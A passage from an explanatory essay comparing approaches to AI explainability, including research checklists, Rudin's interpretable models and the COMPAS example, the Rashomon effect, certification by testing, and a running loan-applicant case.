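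At least 7 of the 34 must have found explanations helpful without knowing how to check them, because the two shares total more than 100%. The explanations may have helped these people, but their reports are weak evidence of it. Moshkovitz and colleagues add that people with good experiences may have been more likely to respond.

The paper ends with a checklist for future research:

1. Define precisely what the explanation should achieve, and for whom.
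2. Make claims that an experiment could refute.
3. Test faithfulness in a way that fits the stated goal, instead of showing pictures that look right.
4. Describe a concrete use, not a vague benefit such as "helps trust".
5. Evaluate the explanation with people in the intended setting, or use an automated measure that predicts how people perform on that task.

A proposal to show the toy lender's officers SHAP scores "to increase trust" would fail the fourth item. A better claim would be that officers who see the scores catch more applications with a mistyped debt. Researchers could plant such errors in half the files and count how many the officers find. In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, a blog post about the paper he co-wrote, Srinivas (2026) says that missing some items doesn't make a paper bad and that his team's own papers don't always meet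 them.

Moshkovitz and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that many current methods are so flawed that building theory around them would waste time. They reply that they want goals and tests for future methods, not theorems about existing ones. The second is that quick, informal methods help practitioners now. They agree, but think neglecting foundations does more harm in the long run. The third is that deep learning produced working methods long before anyone had a theory of them, and explanation research could do the same. They reply that deep learning researchers could see their progress because predictions became measurably more accurate, while explanation researchers have no comparable measure.

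This last reply is convincing, but it is a stronger argument for better evaluation than for formal definitions. Deep learning advanced without agreement on what learning is, because researchers could compare results on shared tests. Srinivas hopes for a test of explanations modelled on the ImageNet competition in image recognition. The paper itself does not advocate a single benchmark for evaluation with people, since audiences and tasks differ.

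Counterfactual explanations show that a clear definition isn't enough to make an explanation useful. Moshkovitz and colleagues praise these explanations for having a precise objective, but in Haag's meta-analysis the explanations had an average effect of about zero on decisions made with AI. They were designed to tell applicants what to change, not to help an officer judge whether a score is right. Under the repair programme, researchers would check that an explanation's purpose fits the task before running the experiment, but the programme can't guarantee that a useful explanation exists for every task.

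### Simpler models: remove the need for a second account

Rudin mainly argues that an interpretable model supplies its own explanation, which matches what the model computes. With an opaque model, people have to troubleshoot both the model and its explanation. They also have trouble combining the model's output with information of their own. For example, COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, doesn't take the seriousness of the current crime into account. Judges have to allow for that themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know it is left out.

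COMPAS also uses more than 130 inputs. If people mistype 1% of them, and the errors are independent, about 73% of questionnaires will contain at least one error. Rudin compares it with a model that needs only age, sex and the number of past offences:

- If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
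- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

An algorithm called CORELS found these rules by making the following sum as small as possible:

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The number λ is the penalty for each rule. Suppose three rules misclassify 34% of cases and twenty rules misclassify 30%. With λ = 0.01, the sums of error rate and penalty are 0.37 and 0.50, so the algorithm selects the three rules. With λ = 0.001, they are 0.343 and 0.32, so it selects the twenty.

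On data from Broward County, Florida, the three rules and COMPAS had similar rates of correct and false predictions. This is a good reason not to buy COMPAS, but it is weak evidence that simple models can match complicated ones. As Rudin notes, experts designed COMPAS by hand, and its documentation suggests that courts could interpret it if its owner didn't keep it secret.

A readable model can still be objectionable. The three rules predict arrest for a 19-year-old man with no prior offences because of his age and sex, though he can at least see this and dispute it.

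Rudin concludes that complex models usually have no significant advantage over simpler ones on tables of meaningful features such as income and debt. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. According to Rudin, interpretable models predicted equally well on the same data, and one of them won a prize. In an earlier project on failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Rudin's team gained much more by reading the models to find errors in the data and then correcting them.

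People often assume that more interpretable models must be less accurate. Rudin traces one influential picture of this trade-off to DARPA's 2016 announcement, which included a chart of accuracy falling as explainability rises. The chart has no numbers on its axes and is not based on any dataset.

Her evidence has limits. She chose the cases herself and helped build both the three-rule model and the prizewinning credit model. The cases date from 2018 or earlier, and both simple and complex methods have changed since. A lender today would have to repeat the comparison on its own data.

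A simple model may still need explaining. In Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey, three of the nine people who used only interpretable models found it hard to understand the results or explain them to end users. Simplicity also does not guarantee recourse, as Eva's case showed.

### Why many models can be equally good

Rudin explains the success of simple models by the "Rashomon effect". *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) credits the statistician Leo Breiman with this name for cases in which many different models are about equally accurate. It alludes to Akira Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. *Can we Agree?* (2023) defines the set of good models as

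R = { f in F such that L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

F is the set of models under consideration, L(f) is model f's error on the training data, f* is the best model, and ε is the extra error someone will tolerate.

A large set of good models probably contains a simple one. If every model had a position between 0 and 10, and only those at whole numbers were simple, every model would be within 0.5 of a simple one. Good models filling the range from 3.2 to 7.4 would include four simple ones, at 4, 5, 6 and 7, but those filling only the range from 3.2 to 3.8 would include none. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) makes the same argument for models that differ in many ways at once, provided that every complex model has a simple one close to it.

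It is usually impossible to see the whole set, but *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests a quick check. If very different algorithms perform about equally well on the data, the set is probably large and it is worth looking for a simple model.

*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) attributes the effect to noise in the world. Two borrowers with identical applications may behave differently because one later loses her job. No formula can predict that from the application, so many formulas reach roughly the same accuracy. The argument for simpler models is therefore strong for loans and reoffending, but weaker for recognising a bird in a clear photograph, where the pixels nearly determine the answer and a complicated model can gain by using them more precisely.

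The argument also shows only that a simple model probably exists. Finding it can be computationally hard, and a mathematically simple model may not be clear to Anna.

Having many good models creates another problem for her. Suppose the lender finds that a different formula predicts repayment equally well:

Score = 0.4 × income − 0.5 × debt + 4 × years in job

With the same threshold of 20, Anna now scores 16 − 7 + 12 = 21 and gets the loan. Both formulas are readable, and each is a faithful explanation of its own decision. But Anna can't learn from either one why the lender uses the formula that refuses her. Rudin welcomes the freedom to choose between such models because it lets experts pick one that makes sense to them. Anna could still reasonably ask for the reasons behind the choice.

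### Images and language

Rudin describes a neural network that classifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training images. During training, it selects prototypes, such as the typical head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. It then finds the parts of a new photograph most similar to each prototype and adds up the weighted similarities. The displayed comparisons are part of this calculation, so no second model has to reconstruct them. Rudin reports that such networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were built from.

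However, these networks still compute similarity through many layers of opaque arithmetic. A birdwatcher can see that the network matched one bird's throat to another's, but not whether it relied on colour, texture or a flaw in the photograph. Rudin says there can be no single definition of interpretability, and she counts such networks as interpretable because experts also explain images by pointing to parts. She also says she has never met a high-stakes problem that needs a complete black box, but that claim depends on defining interpretability this broadly.

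Large language models have no known interpretable form, so replacing one with an interpretable model is hardly an option yet. Afroogh and colleagues hope that mechanistic analysis may someday help. Until then, a hospital that wants a language model to summarise patients' notes can follow Rudin's advice only by doing without the model.

### Testing: certify the output instead

Afroogh and colleagues argue from the premise that people rely on many things they don't understand. Scientists still don't fully know how the common painkiller acetaminophen works, even after decades of use. Patients take it because it was tested in clinical trials and they trust their doctors and pharmacists. The researchers want reliance on AI systems to be justified in the same way. Experts in each field would agree on tests, certify how a system performs under controlled conditions, and record its accuracy as circumstances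 change. Qualified outsiders could challenge its outputs.

Developers would keep LIME, SHAP and similar tools for debugging, under the name "model-centred interpretability". The proposal also includes evaluative AI, so users would still receive some information. The researchers object to presenting a rough account of an opaque model as the reason for its decision.

This approach suits systems in which several language models call tools and one another in an order not fixed beforehand. A short explanation given afterwards could easily miss the step that caused a failure. Afroogh and colleagues recommend records that nobody can secretly alter and rules that the software enforces while it runs.

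*Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) gives a theoretical reason for such a fallback. It treats explaining as a search for a path between what the explainer knows and what the listener knows. The search can fail even if the explainer has complete knowledge, communicates perfectly and shares the listener's interests. Some explanations may therefore be out of reach, though this argument doesn't show how often that happens in practice.

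Afroogh and colleagues cite as evidence the trial in which a biased AI with explanations made clinicians less accurate. But accuracy fell at least as much without explanations, so the trial doesn't show that explanations caused the decline.

### Must an incomplete explanation mislead?

Afroogh and colleagues also claim that post hoc explanation is paradoxical. Their first paradox is that a faithful account of a large model is too complicated to understand, while an understandable account is too simple to be faithful. The second concerns explanations that use a proxy, a simpler model M₂ that stands in for the opaque model M₁:

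- If M₂ matches M₁ completely and faithfully, M₁ was understandable after all and nobody needed M₂.
- If M₂ doesn't match M₁ in this way, someone needs a third model to explain how the two are related. The third model raises the same problem, and so on without end.

They compare this with Russell's paradox in set theory, but neither branch contains a contradiction. In the first, M₂ has served its purpose, which is no more paradoxical than a treatment ending the need for treatment by curing the patient.

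The second branch depends on confusing incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones. Suppose the toy lender replaces its formula with a neural network and tells Anna, "With a debt of 6,000 euros and everything else unchanged, you would have got the loan." This statement covers a tiny part of the network's behaviour, but it can be exactly true, and an engineer can check it by running the network once, without a third model. Moshkovitz and colleagues also note that a counterfactual explanation can be perfectly faithful to a model's decision boundary.

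A true but partial statement can mislead if the listener extends it too far. Anna would probably assume that a debt of 5,000 euros would also be low enough. That holds for the toy formula, but a network could refuse her at that level, as Cheon and colleagues' example of credit use showed. The lender could prevent the mistake by testing every debt from 0 to 6,000 euros and telling her the result. Whether an incomplete explanation misleads people depends on what they infer from it, which researchers can test by asking them to predict the model's other decisions.

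The objection is stronger against a proxy meant to stand in for the whole model. Rudin writes that "explanations must be wrong", since a proxy that was always right could replace the original. If the proxy agrees with the model in 90% of cases, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and the person who receives one can't tell whether it is wrong. A lender that sends each applicant one such explanation can't fix this by reporting how often the proxy agrees with the model on average.

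### What a certificate leaves unanswered for Anna

Suppose an expert panel certifies that the lender's network correctly predicted repayment for 900 of 1,000 past borrowers. This is useful to the lender and its regulator, but Anna can't tell from it whether refusing her a loan was a mistake. The accuracy rate may not apply to people like her, because all 1,000 borrowers got loans. The comparison with medicine fails here, since a patient can often notice that a drug isn't working and ask for another.

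An expert who reviewed Anna's own file could help her more. If the lender had recorded her debt wrongly, the expert could find the error by comparing the file with her bank statements, without knowing how the network works. But if Anna thinks the network penalises people who have recently changed jobs, the expert has to find out how it treats them. If she wants to know what to change, someone has to run the network on altered applications and tell her the results, which is a counterfactual explanation.

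*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) points out that European legal and policy texts treat explainability both as a way to build trust and as a right that lets people act, for example by contesting a decision. Certification could replace explanations as a source of trust, but not as a means of contesting decisions, and European law already requires lenders to explain some decisions. Rudin's remedy would help Anna if a readable model works for the loan data. A post hoc explanation that the lender writes and selects is less safe, because the lender may not want her to contest the refusal.

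Afroogh and colleagues acknowledge other risks. Experts have their own biases, reviews could delay the use of good systems, and powerful interests could capture the panels. People without access to certified experts could also end up worse off than people with access.

### Explainability as a relation

*Explainability Is Not a Feature*, a position paper from the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, attributes these disputes to the habit of treating explainability as a technical property of a model. It describes explainability as a relation that depends on people's roles, the decision and the risks. It also argues that exhaustive explanations can undermine trust, so explanations should be selective and have a purpose.

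*Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) divides the setting into four factors: who receives the explanation, what harm the system could do, which rules apply, and whether the organisation needs explanations to operate. In Anna's case, the first three favour a short explanation that she can use to contest the refusal. An engineer repairing the same network has more time and technical knowledge, and can use a longer one.

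On this view, a lender could use all three remedies by adopting a readable formula for its decisions, having outsiders test it on new borrowers, and giving applicants contrastive answers based on it. A hospital with an image classifier might rely mainly on testing and reserve attribution for its engineers.

The relational view needs one restriction. The explanation Anna needs depends on her situation, but anything it says about whether the model used her debt must be true. Otherwise, a company could defend a false explanation as suitable for its audience.

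### Disagreements about facts and about aims

Experiments could settle some of the dispute, while other parts depend on what people want explanations to achieve.

| Question | Kind | How to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Can an interpretable model predict as well on this task? | Fact | Train both kinds on the same data and compare their errors on new cases |
| Does an explanation help users more than a plain statement of accuracy? | Fact | Give each to a random half of the users |
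| Do automated scores identify explanations that help people? | Fact | Compare the scores with people's results on the task |
| Is the purpose to build trust, improve decisions or let people contest them? | Aim | Ask whose interests the explanation should serve |
| Should Anna get reasons even if they change nothing? | Aim | Decide what a lender owes the people it refuses |
| How much accuracy is a readable rule worth? | Aim | Weigh the cost of extra errors against the benefit of being able to check the rule |

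Afroogh and colleagues adopt DARPA's aim of appropriate trust among end users and judge the field mainly by whether it achieves that aim. Someone who wants explanations to help people contest decisions can accept much of their evidence and still reject their conclusion. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that understanding a model may sometimes be a goal in itself, so their checklist doesn't settle which aim should come first.

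Rudin makes two policy proposals that would force organisations to answer the first question in the table. The weaker one would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, information that is now missing for most systems. The stronger one would forbid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. It would also require a regulator to decide how small a difference counts as equal. If a readable formula wrongly refused 3 more applicants in every 1,000, the regulator would have to weigh those 3 people against the many others who could check their own refusals.
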